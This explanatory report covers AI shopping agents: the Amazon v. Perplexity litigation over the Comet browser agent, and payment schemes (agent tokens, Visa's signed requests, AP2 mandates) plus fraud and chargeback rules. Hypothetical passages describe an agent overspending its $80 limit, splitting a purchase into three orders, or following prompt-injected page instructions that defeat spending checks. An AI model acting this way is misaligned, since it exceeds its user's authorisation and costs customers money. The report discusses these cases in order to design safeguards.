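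The judges who heard the appeal on 11 June sounded sceptical of Perplexity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). One of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, Stockopedia reports. On 4 August the panel nevertheless vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court.

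Amazon asked a larger group of 11 judges to rehear the appeal. On 10 September the court refused, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September, a day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). This appears to be the latest step in the case, and the lower court has not yet decided who wins.

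### Screenshots out, instructions back

The panel drew its clearest description of Comet from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF is a digital rights group, and an amicus brief is an argument from someone who isn't a party to the case. Comet has three parts: a browser, an assistant inside the browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. The first two run on the customer's computer. A search for the coffee grinder would go like this:

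1. The customer tells the assistant to find a grinder on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
5. The assistant follows them in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon.

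Amazon's server exchanges messages only with the browser, in steps 2 and 5. The customer's password stays on their computer, according to EFF.

None of the network traffic runs directly between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's, which supports Perplexity's position. But Perplexity's servers work out what to click, which supports Amazon's.

### Two theories of access

The main law in the case is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute of 1986. To win a civil claim under it, a service must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation. The service must also show that the defendant obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

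In the district court, Judge Chesney found that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and treated the two permissions as separate requirements. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook data to send promotional messages, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit held it liable. On this theory, a customer can let an agent into an account only until the service objects.

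The appeals court first asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had interpreted access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person or company. It considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced", that the customer used to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the panel held that this alone didn't count as access. It therefore didn't have to decide whose authorisation counted.

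The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had assumed access without much analysis. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go onto Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The panel found Comet closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user. Comet's assistant does much more than that extension, since it also presses buttons, but neither company's servers contacted the website's servers.

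The panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose customers to prosecution for using an AI browser. The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a civil one, and under the rule of lenity, courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour.

Amazon made a parallel claim under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which defines access more broadly and includes causing input to a computer. The panel held that the law still applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that this person was again the customer. This part of the ruling seems easier to dispute, because a company whose server chooses which button to click arguably also causes the input.

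### Cloud agents and agents left alone

The two theories give similar results only if the provider runs the browser itself or the agent acts with little direction. The table assumes that the service has told the provider to stop and that the other CFAA requirements are met.

| Agent | District court's theory | Appeals court's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent, directed by the customer | Provider probably liable | Provider probably not liable, because the customer accesses the service |
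| Cloud agent, directed by the customer | Provider probably liable | Open, because the provider's servers contact the service directly |
| Local agent, working unattended | Provider probably liable | Open, because the customer directs less of what happens |
| Cloud agent, working unattended | Provider probably liable | Open, with the weakest defence for the provider |

The fact that helped Perplexity most was that its agent's requests reached the shop through the customer's computer, whereas a cloud agent's requests come from the provider's own servers. Cooley expects agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay to carry more legal risk. Meta's Muse is a cloud agent, so the ruling protects Meta much less than it protects Perplexity.

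Meta could still argue that the customer operates the remote browser. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses two relevant cases in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In *Cablevision*, a court held that the customers of a remote video recorder made the copies, because they pressed the button. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. Goldman believes RMG gave brokers its software but also relayed their purchases through its own network addresses.

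The law would be odd if it depended entirely on where the browser runs, because the customer can give the same instruction and the shop can receive the same order whether the browser is on a laptop or in a data centre. The ruling also gives agent providers a legal reason to build local agents, which are the hardest for a service to distinguish from the customer or to block without blocking the customer too.

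Unattended agents raise a different problem. Suppose the customer tells a local agent to buy the grinder when its price falls below $60, then goes to bed. The requests still come from the customer's computer, but the panel had noted that Comet's assistant couldn't work wholly independently because it relied on the user's direction as well as on Perplexity's servers. A standing instruction is still a direction, but a court might give it less weight than one from a customer watching the screen.

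In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that a customer can be present without choosing to visit its store. Someone might say "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system would then choose Amazon, present the stored login and click through the account pages. In that case, Amazon argued, Perplexity makes all the decisions. Much the same is true of a customer who asks for a grinder under $80 from any shop. The refusal to rehear the appeal doesn't settle this argument, because a court can decline a rehearing without endorsing every part of a ruling. An agent provider could reduce the risk by having the customer approve each shop before the agent first visits it.

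The ruling rests mainly on two facts, that Perplexity's servers didn't contact Amazon's and that the assistant depended on the customer's direction. Both come from an early stage of the case, when the panel had to judge only who was likely to win. Amazon alleges in its amended complaint that Perplexity told the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon proves that those servers contacted its store directly, the first fact no longer holds.

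### What a service can still do

The panel considered two statutes and one product, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Rijo (2026) therefore goes too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by writing that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". A shop also doesn't need a statute to refuse a request that reaches its own server.

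The decision doesn't require any service to admit agents, and Amazon may still use technical blocks. It also doesn't require agents to identify themselves, whether by a user-agent string or by signing their requests. Because it removes one possible penalty for a local agent that stays anonymous, Amazon still has to detect Comet before blocking it.

Amazon can also sue for breach of contract. In a footnote, the panel said that its decision doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Contract terms mattered in an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022. Later that year, Ropes & Gray recounts, the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

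A contract claim against an agent provider may be harder to win. Amazon's terms most clearly bind the customers who accepted them, and its message to Muse's users refers to conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted the terms, or find another legal basis for holding Perplexity responsible when customers break them.

Other state-law claims also remain open. Ropes & Gray lists unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, here a company's servers. The panel expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence.

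Finally, Amazon can act against the customer's account. The ruling may make this more tempting, because the reasoning that protects the agent provider treats the customer as the person who enters the store. Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring computer-access claims against customers. The panel's concern about prosecuting ordinary users suggests a court would resist such claims, but Amazon doesn't need a court to suspend an account under its own terms.

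### Research, browsers and consumer choice

Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity because they feared how Amazon's legal theory would affect other software. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University joined, argues that a tool is in the same legal position as its user when it reads, at the user's request, something the user is allowed to read.

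The brief gives examples from journalism and research, such as the Citizen Browser Project, which built a browser that volunteers used to share what Facebook and YouTube showed them. If a cease-and-desist letter could make such a tool illegal, a company under investigation could stop the research by sending one. The ACLU cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been delayed, changed or cancelled. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit.

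One reply is that Power Ventures also had its users' consent and still lost. Another is that Congress could protect research without protecting shopping agents, and the Knight Institute has itself proposed a safe harbour for public-interest research. But a court can't easily make that distinction under present law, because *Van Buren* rejected a reading of the CFAA that depended on a person's purpose. A rule that barred Comet could well bar the volunteers' browser too.

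EFF, joined by Mozilla and three other organisations, also argued that most Amazon pages are public. Anyone can look at a grinder without logging in, and the page is still public when the visitor is logged in. Amazon accepts that the CFAA doesn't cover public websites, but it objects to the assistant working inside customers' accounts. EFF's argument is therefore stronger for searching for a grinder than for buying one, which uses a saved card and address. The panel didn't rely on EFF's argument.

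The same brief warns that Amazon's theory would let websites forbid password managers and screen readers. A shop would have little reason to forbid a screen reader, but the general worry has some basis. In 2020 Facebook invoked anti-hacking laws to threaten the makers of Friendly, a browser that changes how Facebook looks.

EFF's last argument is about competition. Amazon's assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while Comet can compare shops. To illustrate the harm to consumers, EFF cites an estimate that weaker airfare comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year. Amazon could fairly answer that a price comparison site doesn't log in to customers' accounts and place orders. Still, the panel accepted that consumer choice mattered, and wrote that an injunction would impair it and hold back a new technology.

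### Security and advertising

Amazon's main public argument is security. In its request for a rehearing, it called AI agents "potentially destructive" and said website owners are best placed to guard against the agents' mistakes, according to MLex (2026). An agent with access to a customer's account can do damage if it misunderstands a page or follows a malicious instruction hidden in one.

EFF says Perplexity doesn't receive the customer's password, which resolves part of this. But its description doesn't cover the agent's mistakes, or private details such as past orders that may appear in the screenshots. The panel found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing based on the evidence at that stage. Amazon would have a better case if it could show specific losses the assistant had caused.

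Amazon also said that the assistant made shopping worse for customers and might not choose the best product or price. According to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon really wanted to protect its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. The panel considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract. Lost advertising would be a more concrete harm but a poor basis for an injunction, which normally requires harm that money can't repair. Amazon's motive doesn't decide the case, since a company may enforce a valid contract for selfish reasons.

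The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, raised a broader objection when it backed Amazon's request for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the group's complaint that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The panel had ruled only on access and left tort claims open. If Comet's assistant ordered four hundred grinders by mistake, the customer would count as the one who accessed Amazon's store, but a court would still have to decide whether Perplexity should pay for the grinders.

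## Payments that carry proof of an agent

When an agent buys something, the payment involves companies that never saw its visit to the shop. Until recently, these companies couldn't distinguish an agent's card payment from the cardholder's own. Card networks and Google have now designed ways to mark an agent's payments, some of which also let another company enforce the customer's spending limit.

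### What a card payment tells each company

Suppose the customer buys the coffee grinder by hand, for $78 with tax and delivery. The shop passes the card details and the total to its payment processor, the company that handles card payments for it. The processor asks the card network for approval, and the network forwards the request to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The bank checks the account, estimates the risk of fraud and approves or refuses the payment. In outline, it receives this:

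```
Card:            [number and expiry date]
Amount:          78.00 USD
Merchant:        Shop Example, household appliances
Type:            online purchase
Security code:   matches
Address:         matches
```

The shop knows what was in the cart and how the visitor moved through the site. The processor may have some details of the browser if its own form collected the card number. The bank can compare the merchant and the amount with the customer's past spending, but the bank and the network don't normally learn that the customer bought a grinder.

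A GUI agent that types the same card number produces the same message. The security code and address match because the customer gave the agent the right ones. If the shop has the customer's card on file, the agent doesn't need the number. In either case, the bank can't tell from the message who filled in the form or that the customer set a limit of $80.

### A card number for one agent

A payment token is a substitute card number that the card network can link to the real one. Phone wallets have used such tokens for years. A token for an agent can also be limited to a single use, one shop or a maximum amount.

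Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, describes how an agent pays with one:

1. The customer logs in to the agent provider and authorises the agent to buy things.
2. The provider requests a token for the customer's card from the card network.
3. The agent types the token into the card field on the shop's ordinary checkout page, where it looks like any other card number.
4. The processor forwards the token, and the network exchanges it for the real card number before the request reaches the bank.

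*Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) explains that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before the agent can use such tokens. Mastercard therefore knows which agent a token belongs to and can tell the bank that an agent made the payment. The customer doesn't sign anything in this design. The bank relies on Mastercard to vouch for the agent and check the token.

This works even if the agent clicks through a website built for people. The bank can then recognise a GUI agent while the shop sees only a browser and a card number.

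Mastercard doesn't let registered agents pay with a card saved at the shop, even when they're logged in to the customer's account, because the bank couldn't tell that an agent made the payment. The GUI agent that bought the grinder with a saved card would have broken this rule. But Mastercard relies on agents to comply and requires nothing of shops, so an unregistered agent can still pay with a saved card.

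### Visa's signed requests

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) identifies the agent to the shop. A Visa-approved agent signs its web requests using Web Bot Auth with some additional rules, and the shop or its content delivery network checks the signature against a key in Visa's directory. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain that a tag in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. A shop could let any approved agent read its catalogue but apply stricter checks at the checkout. Mastercard's scheme uses the same kind of signature with its own tag.

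The protocol also describes signatures for recognising the customer and for payment. If the customer consents, the agent can pass on an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number or a Payment Account Reference, which identifies a card account but can't be used to pay. The shop can then credit the grinder purchase to the customer's loyalty account. It can also link the order to earlier purchases with the same card, which some customers might not want.

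The signature on a web request reaches only the shop, because it isn't part of the message the processor sends to the bank. The bank learns that an agent is involved only if the payment itself identifies one, for example through an agent token.

Visa says the protocol lets a shop verify that the agent has the user's permission to act. But like other Web Bot Auth signatures, the protocol's signature doesn't include a price limit, so an order for a $180 grinder would pass the same check as an order for a $78 one.

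Mastercard's guide is inconsistent about how to check these signatures. It tells shops to block any signature that is valid for more than eight minutes, but its own example is valid for an hour. Its sample code accepts Visa's two tags but rejects Mastercard's, so a shop that copied the code without testing it would turn away some of the agents it meant to admit.

### The $80 limit as a signed condition

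The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also records what the customer allowed. Google announced it in September 2025, and work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which malicious text on a page changes what an agent does. AP2 therefore treats the agent as a possible attacker and has ordinary software at other companies check each purchase against conditions the customer approved.

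These conditions are in two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. A mandate is open while it only sets conditions and closed once it refers to a specific purchase.

Suppose the customer is about to go out and wants the agent to buy a grinder within the hour. The open payment mandate might contain this:

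```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 8000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "shop_1", "name": "Shop Example" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "[hash of the open checkout mandate]" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "[the agent's public key]" },
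  "iat": 1796133600,
  "exp": 1796137200
}
```

The limit is 8,000 because AP2 amounts are in cents. This limit allows a total of exactly $80, so a customer who wants to spend "under $80" would need 7,999. The other two constraints restrict the payment to one shop and link it to the checkout mandate. The `cnf` line contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it without the agent's private key. The last two lines make the mandate valid for one hour.

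AP2's standard condition for goods uses product numbers, so the checkout mandate can't be written for just "a coffee grinder". The agent has to search first and list the acceptable models, such as `grinder_12` and `grinder_15`, with a quantity of one. When it buys one, it reveals only that entry to the shop, and the other stays hidden behind a hash.

The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts both open mandates and sends them to a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls, such as one in a wallet app. The customer reads the conditions there and approves them with a fingerprint, and the app signs the mandates with the customer's key.
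2. The agent fills a cart through the shop's API. The shop returns a signed checkout for `grinder_12` with standard delivery, at $78.
3. The agent writes a closed payment mandate for 7,800 cents and a closed checkout mandate, and signs both. Each includes a hash of the shop's signed checkout, so the agent can't use them for a different cart.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the customer's card details. The provider verifies the signatures, confirms that 7,800 is no more than 8,000, and obtains a payment token.
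5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which confirms that the customer allowed this product and quantity and that the cart hasn't changed.
6. The shop's processor checks the payment mandates, which travel with the token, and requests the payment.
7. The processor and the shop each send back a signed receipt.

In the last step, the bank receives a card payment that uses a token. AP2 lets the other companies add a signal that an agent was involved and share the payment mandate with the network and the bank, but requires neither. A bank that receives only the token has to trust that the credential provider and the processor checked the limit.

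Splitting the mandates also means that the shop doesn't need to know how much the customer was willing to pay, though in practice it may find out. Under UCP, the agent includes the payment mandate in its message to the shop's checkout. Mandates are signed but not encrypted, so the shop could read the limit unless the credential provider hides it in some other way.

### What happens to a $180 order

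Suppose the shop raises its price after the customer leaves, and the total for `grinder_12` comes to $180. The shop's check succeeds because the product is on the list and the checkout mandate has no condition about price. The credential provider then compares the total of 18,000 cents with the limit of 8,000 and refuses to issue a token. It returns the error `invalid_mandate`, and the agent would need a new mandate from the customer to proceed. The $85 order with express delivery fails in the same way, since the limit applies to the total.

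| How the agent pays | Does the $180 order go through? | Does it work on an ordinary checkout page? |
|---|---|---|
| Card number, typed or on file | Yes, unless the bank suspects fraud | Yes |
| Agent token for this shop, with no amount limit | Yes, unless the bank suspects fraud | Yes |
| Agent token with an $80 limit | No, the network can refuse it | Yes |
| Any card, with a Trusted Agent Protocol signature | Yes, because the signature has no price limit | Yes, if the shop or its network checks signatures |
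| AP2 mandate with an $80 limit | No, the credential provider refuses it | No, the shop needs an API |

The mandate would not stop every $180 mistake. If the agent misunderstood the customer and wrote 18,000, and the customer approved it without reading closely, every check would pass. The trusted surface makes this less likely by showing the limit on a screen the agent can't alter, but people often approve such screens out of habit.

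The agent could also spend $180 in three orders of $60, because the limit applies to each payment. AP2 forbids the agent from using an open mandate again unless its last attempt was rejected. But an agent following malicious instructions might ignore that rule, and AP2 allows the credential provider, network and processor to reject the extra orders but doesn't require them to, though it probably should. For customers who want repeat purchases, AP2 has a separate budget condition that caps total spending, and the company that checks it must keep a running total.

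The units could also cause errors. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its short examples gives 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 80.00 might set a limit of 80 cents, which would only block purchases. The example for the budget condition appears to be in dollars, so a developer who wrote 8,000, meaning $80, could authorise $8,000.

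### What the shop has to build

Agent tokens require the least work from shops because the existing checkout form accepts them. A shop can let its content delivery network check signed requests. VentureBeat quotes Visa calling this "no-code functionality" but adds that a shop may need to connect to Visa's developer platform.

AP2 requires much more from the shop. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the shop to sign each checkout, verify the checkout mandate and return a signed receipt, though the shop can delegate the verification to its processor. The shop also needs a catalogue and a checkout that agents can call. According to the document, an ordinary web checkout is often enough if the customer is present to approve the final cart.

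Mastercard divides its guidance for shops into three levels. The first needs few changes to the website. The second, described in Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, adds ways for the shop to recognise the customer and verify payment credentials itself. The third is programmatic checkout. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* says this level includes an API that records what the customer wants and rejects purchases that don't match. In March 2026, Mastercard also published Verifiable Intent, a signed record developed with Google that links the customer's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that Google calls it compatible with AP2.

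For a small shop, a token with an $80 limit provides much of the benefit at almost no cost, but it doesn't restrict what the agent buys. If an agent bought a $78 blender by mistake, the purchase would be within the token's limit. Under an AP2 mandate, the shop would refuse the purchase because the blender isn't on the mandate's list.

The designs also differ in how freely customers can choose an agent. Mastercard, Visa and American Express certify agents before letting them use the networks' tokens, and someone running their own copy of an open-source agent probably won't be able to get it certified. Mastercard advises shops not to block such agents solely for lacking certification, and to apply the usual checks for online card payments.

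AP2 has two ways to establish that the customer approved a mandate. In the first, the customer holds a credential from an issuer that the shop and the payment companies trust, such as a bank, and can use it with many agents. In the second, the agent provider signs on the customer's behalf, so every company that checks the mandate must trust that provider. The second way is simpler to set up but favours well-known providers. PayPal, which is adopting AP2, says that trust currently depends on signed mandates and "curated allow-lists".

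### Agents in fraud scoring

A bank or processor usually uses a model to estimate the chance of fraud before approving a payment. The model learns from past payments, nearly all made by hand. A cloud agent's fast purchase from an unfamiliar browser looks to the model much like a thief's scripted test of a stolen card. Visa's *From bot to buyer* states that agents' payments "often trigger the very patterns" that older fraud systems block.

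Retraining the model can create the opposite problem. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 payments a day from browsers in data centres, of which 200 are fraudulent, and refuses them all. Agents then add 9,000 genuine purchases a day from similar browsers, and the fraud rate falls from 20% to 2%. If the bank keeps refusing all these payments, it turns away 9,800 genuine purchases a day. If it retrains its model to accept them because most are now safe, all 200 frauds get through.

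Agent tokens would let the bank separate the two groups. It could accept most of the 9,000 marked payments and stay suspicious of the other 1,000, where the fraud rate is still 20%. Without the tokens, the bank may also be slow to notice its mistake, because it gets no evidence that a payment it refused was genuine. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse, though this would let some fraud through.

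A payment marked as coming from an agent can still be fraudulent. A thief who breaks into a customer's account with the agent provider could make purchases that carry a genuine agent token, and a bank that trusts those tokens might approve the purchases more readily. A low limit on the token or mandate would cap the loss. AP2's payment mandate also has an optional field for risk data that the trusted surface collected when the customer approved. With that data, the companies that check the mandate could assess the customer's own phone instead of a browser in a data centre.

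For agents without tokens, Mastercard suggests checking the security code and billing address, and using 3-D Secure, which lets the bank ask the cardholder to confirm a payment. The code and address add little protection here, because the customer may have given both to the agent. 3-D Secure is a much better check on what the customer wants, but an agent working overnight has to wait until the customer wakes up to confirm the payment.

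There appear to be no first-hand published figures for how often banks wrongly refuse agents' payments or how often payments with agent tokens are fraudulent. Visa's statement includes no rate. In *Mastercard x Checkout*, an interview published by a payment processor, a Mastercard executive hopes the extra data will make fraud rarer than in ordinary online payments. Both companies sell the remedy, so it would help if they or the banks published refusal and fraud rates for marked and unmarked payments.

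### Cards and wallets in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in the United States in November 2026. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reported on 4 December that the wallet was reaching adults on the cheaper Plus plan who hold an eligible American Express card and have access to OpenAI's agent, dots. The agent finds products and prepares the cart, and the customer approves each purchase before checkout. The wallet uses payment tokens, and American Express runs its own risk checks.

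This is the first product in American Express's programme for agents, called Agentic Commerce Experiences (ACE). American Express both issues these cards and runs the network, so it doesn't depend on another company to tell it that an agent is paying. The customer's approval replaces a signed limit. Someone who had asked for a grinder under $80 would see the $180 total and could refuse it, but couldn't leave the agent to buy one while they slept.

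JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given the agents their card numbers, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November relayed in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

The bank has good reason to dislike shared card numbers, because a number stored by an agent provider can be used at any shop, up to the credit limit, by anyone who steals it. But a typed number looks the same whoever types it, so the bank has to recognise agents by other signs. It will probably miss some agents and refuse some customers who typed the number themselves. Customers also lose the option of letting an agent use their card number, which other banks still allow. The block would be easier to defend if JPMorgan offered customers a restricted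 token for whichever agent they chose.

Stripe, a payment processor, completes agents' purchases with a virtual card that works only once. This limits what a thief could do with the number, but merchants complain that the card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. If the fee were one percentage point higher, for example, the shop would lose another 78 cents on the grinder. In a PYMNTS survey, 52% of respondents wanted to choose how to pay when an agent arranges a $300 purchase. Mastercard wants agents to use tokens for the customer's chosen card, which would preserve the card's rewards and controls, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

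Agents' share of all purchases is probably still very small. Mastercard's guide cites a Visa forecast that agents will make millions of purchases by the 2026 holiday season. Visa's network handles hundreds of millions of payments a day, so even ten million agent purchases over a month would be less than a tenth of a percent of that month's payments. The guide also cites Visa's finding that nearly 47% of US shoppers use AI agents for at least one shopping activity, but that figure includes people who ask an assistant to compare grinders and then buy one themselves. The exact share is hard to measure because a network that counts agent tokens misses every purchase an agent makes with a typed or saved card.

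## Disputed purchases and who bears the loss

Suppose the customer who asked for a coffee grinder under $80 finds a $180 charge on their card. They can complain to the bank that issued the card, which can start a chargeback to reverse the payment. If the complaint succeeds, the shop usually loses the money, and if it fails, the customer does. The agent provider normally pays nothing through this process, even if its agent made the mistake.

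### The stages of a chargeback

1. The customer tells the bank what went wrong. The bank generally credits the $180 to the customer first, so for now the bank is out of pocket.
2. The bank chooses a reason code, which classifies the complaint. Visa's 10.4 and Mastercard's 4837 are for payments that the cardholder denies authorising. Visa's 13.3 and Mastercard's 4853 are for complaints about the purchase itself, such as goods that don't match their description.
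3. The card network moves the loss to the acquirer, the company that handles card payments for the shop. The acquirer takes the $180 from the shop and adds a fee. If the shop can't pay, the acquirer bears the loss.
4. The shop either accepts the loss or sends evidence that the order was genuine.
5. The bank weighs the evidence. If the shop wins, it gets the $180 back and the bank charges the customer again. If the shop loses, it has lost the money, the fee and, unless the customer returns it, the grinder. The network can make a final ruling if the two sides still disagree.

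*The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes how the loss falls first on the bank and then moves to the acquirer. The codes come from Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). Chargeflow sells software for fighting chargebacks, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but its guide is unusually detailed.

The reason code given for a dispute can determine who bears the loss. If the customer passed an identity check such as 3-D Secure, or the agent paid with a token from a card network's programme for agents, the bank typically bears the loss from fraud. This protection doesn't cover complaints about the goods, so the shop bears the loss if the customer tells the bank "my agent bought the wrong one" rather than "I never bought this". Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a reason code for an agent's mistake, according to TinyFish's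 *The chargeback form has no box for this*.

Visa can also penalise a shop whose fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of its online Visa sales, if they total at least 1,500 in a month. If customers disputed 0.6% of a large shop's ordinary orders and 6% of those placed by agents, disputes alone would take the shop past 1.5% once agents placed about a sixth of its orders. The 6% is invented, because Chargeflow knows of no published dispute rate for agents.

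### Four explanations for the $180 grinder

The same complaint could follow from four different events:

- A stranger used the agent. A thief broke into the customer's account with the agent provider and ordered the grinder.
- The agent exceeded its instructions. The customer said "under $80" and the agent paid $180.
- The agent followed vague instructions badly. The customer asked for "a good grinder, nothing too expensive".
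- The customer regrets the purchase. They asked for a grinder costing up to $200, received one and changed their mind.

The table compares the evidence available when a GUI agent used the customer's session and saved card with the evidence when an API agent used an access token and a mandate.

| What happened | Web-session log | Token and mandate | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger used the agent | The customer's account, perhaps with a new delivery address | No valid mandate, if only the customer's phone can sign one | The agent provider's login records |
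| The agent exceeded its instructions | The customer's account and home address | A refused payment, or proof of the $80 limit | The mandate or the original request |
| The agent followed vague instructions badly | The same | A valid mandate that allows $180 | Perhaps nothing |
| The customer regrets the purchase | The same | A valid mandate that allows $180 | The original request, if it was specific |

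With only the web log, the shop might recognise the thief, who probably wants the parcel sent somewhere else. It can't tell the other three events apart, because in each the customer's own agent sends the same order to the customer's home. The log might show that the agent looked at several grinders under $80 before choosing the expensive one, which would suggest a price limit but not prove one.

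The web log can also mislead the bank. Under a Visa procedure called Compelling Evidence 3.0, a shop can answer a fraud claim by showing that details such as the network address, device and account match earlier orders that the customer didn't dispute. An order from a local agent would match because the agent runs on the customer's computer, so the shop could win even if a malicious web page had tricked the agent into buying. An order from a cloud agent often wouldn't match, so the shop could lose even if the customer had asked for the purchase.

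If the customer signed a mandate with an $80 limit and a company that should have enforced it let the $180 payment through, the mandate proves the customer right. But if the agent wrongly wrote $180 in the mandate and the customer approved it, the mandate supports the shop. The only record of the customer's "under $80" instruction would then be their conversation with the agent, which the agent provider holds.

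The mandate is also weaker evidence that the customer, rather than a thief, authorized the purchase if the agent provider signs on the customer's behalf, because a thief who has taken over the customer's account with the provider could obtain a valid mandate. A login from an unfamiliar device would suggest a takeover, but again only the provider has that record.

Even the full conversation may not show whether the agent judged badly or the customer regrets the purchase. Whether $180 is "too expensive" for a grinder depends on what the customer had in mind, and a customer with regrets can say afterwards that they meant something cheaper. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every condition the traveller set, but with one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that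 the instruction implied a usable ticket, and complete records would not settle the disagreement.

### US bank accounts and Regulation E

Regulation E is the US rule for electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised payment, usually to $500 at most if the customer reports it promptly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* defines an unauthorised payment as one that someone other than the customer initiated without actual authority and that brought the customer no benefit.

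The definition excludes payments by a person to whom the customer gave an "access device". Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that this term covers a "card, code, or other means of access" to the account. A banking password is therefore an access device. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the customer gave them. The customer is "fully liable" unless they have told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

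The rule is harsh on customers who use agents. A customer who gives an agent provider their banking password and asks for a grinder under $80 would bear the whole cost if the agent bought one for $180. Even if they then deleted the agent's app, they would be liable for later payments until they told the bank that the agent was no longer authorized. The bank would bear the loss from any payments the agent made after that, and because it may be unable to tell them from the customer's own, it would have good reason to insist on a new password.

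The rule gives customers much more protection when a thief steals their password from the agent provider. In the CFPB's example, a consumer shares account details with another company, and a fraudster hacks that company and uses the details to make payments. Those payments are unauthorised, even though the consumer chose to share the details. Carelessness doesn't increase the customer's liability, and a bank's contract can't take these rights away. So a bank that forbids customers to share passwords can't use that ban to make them pay for the theft.

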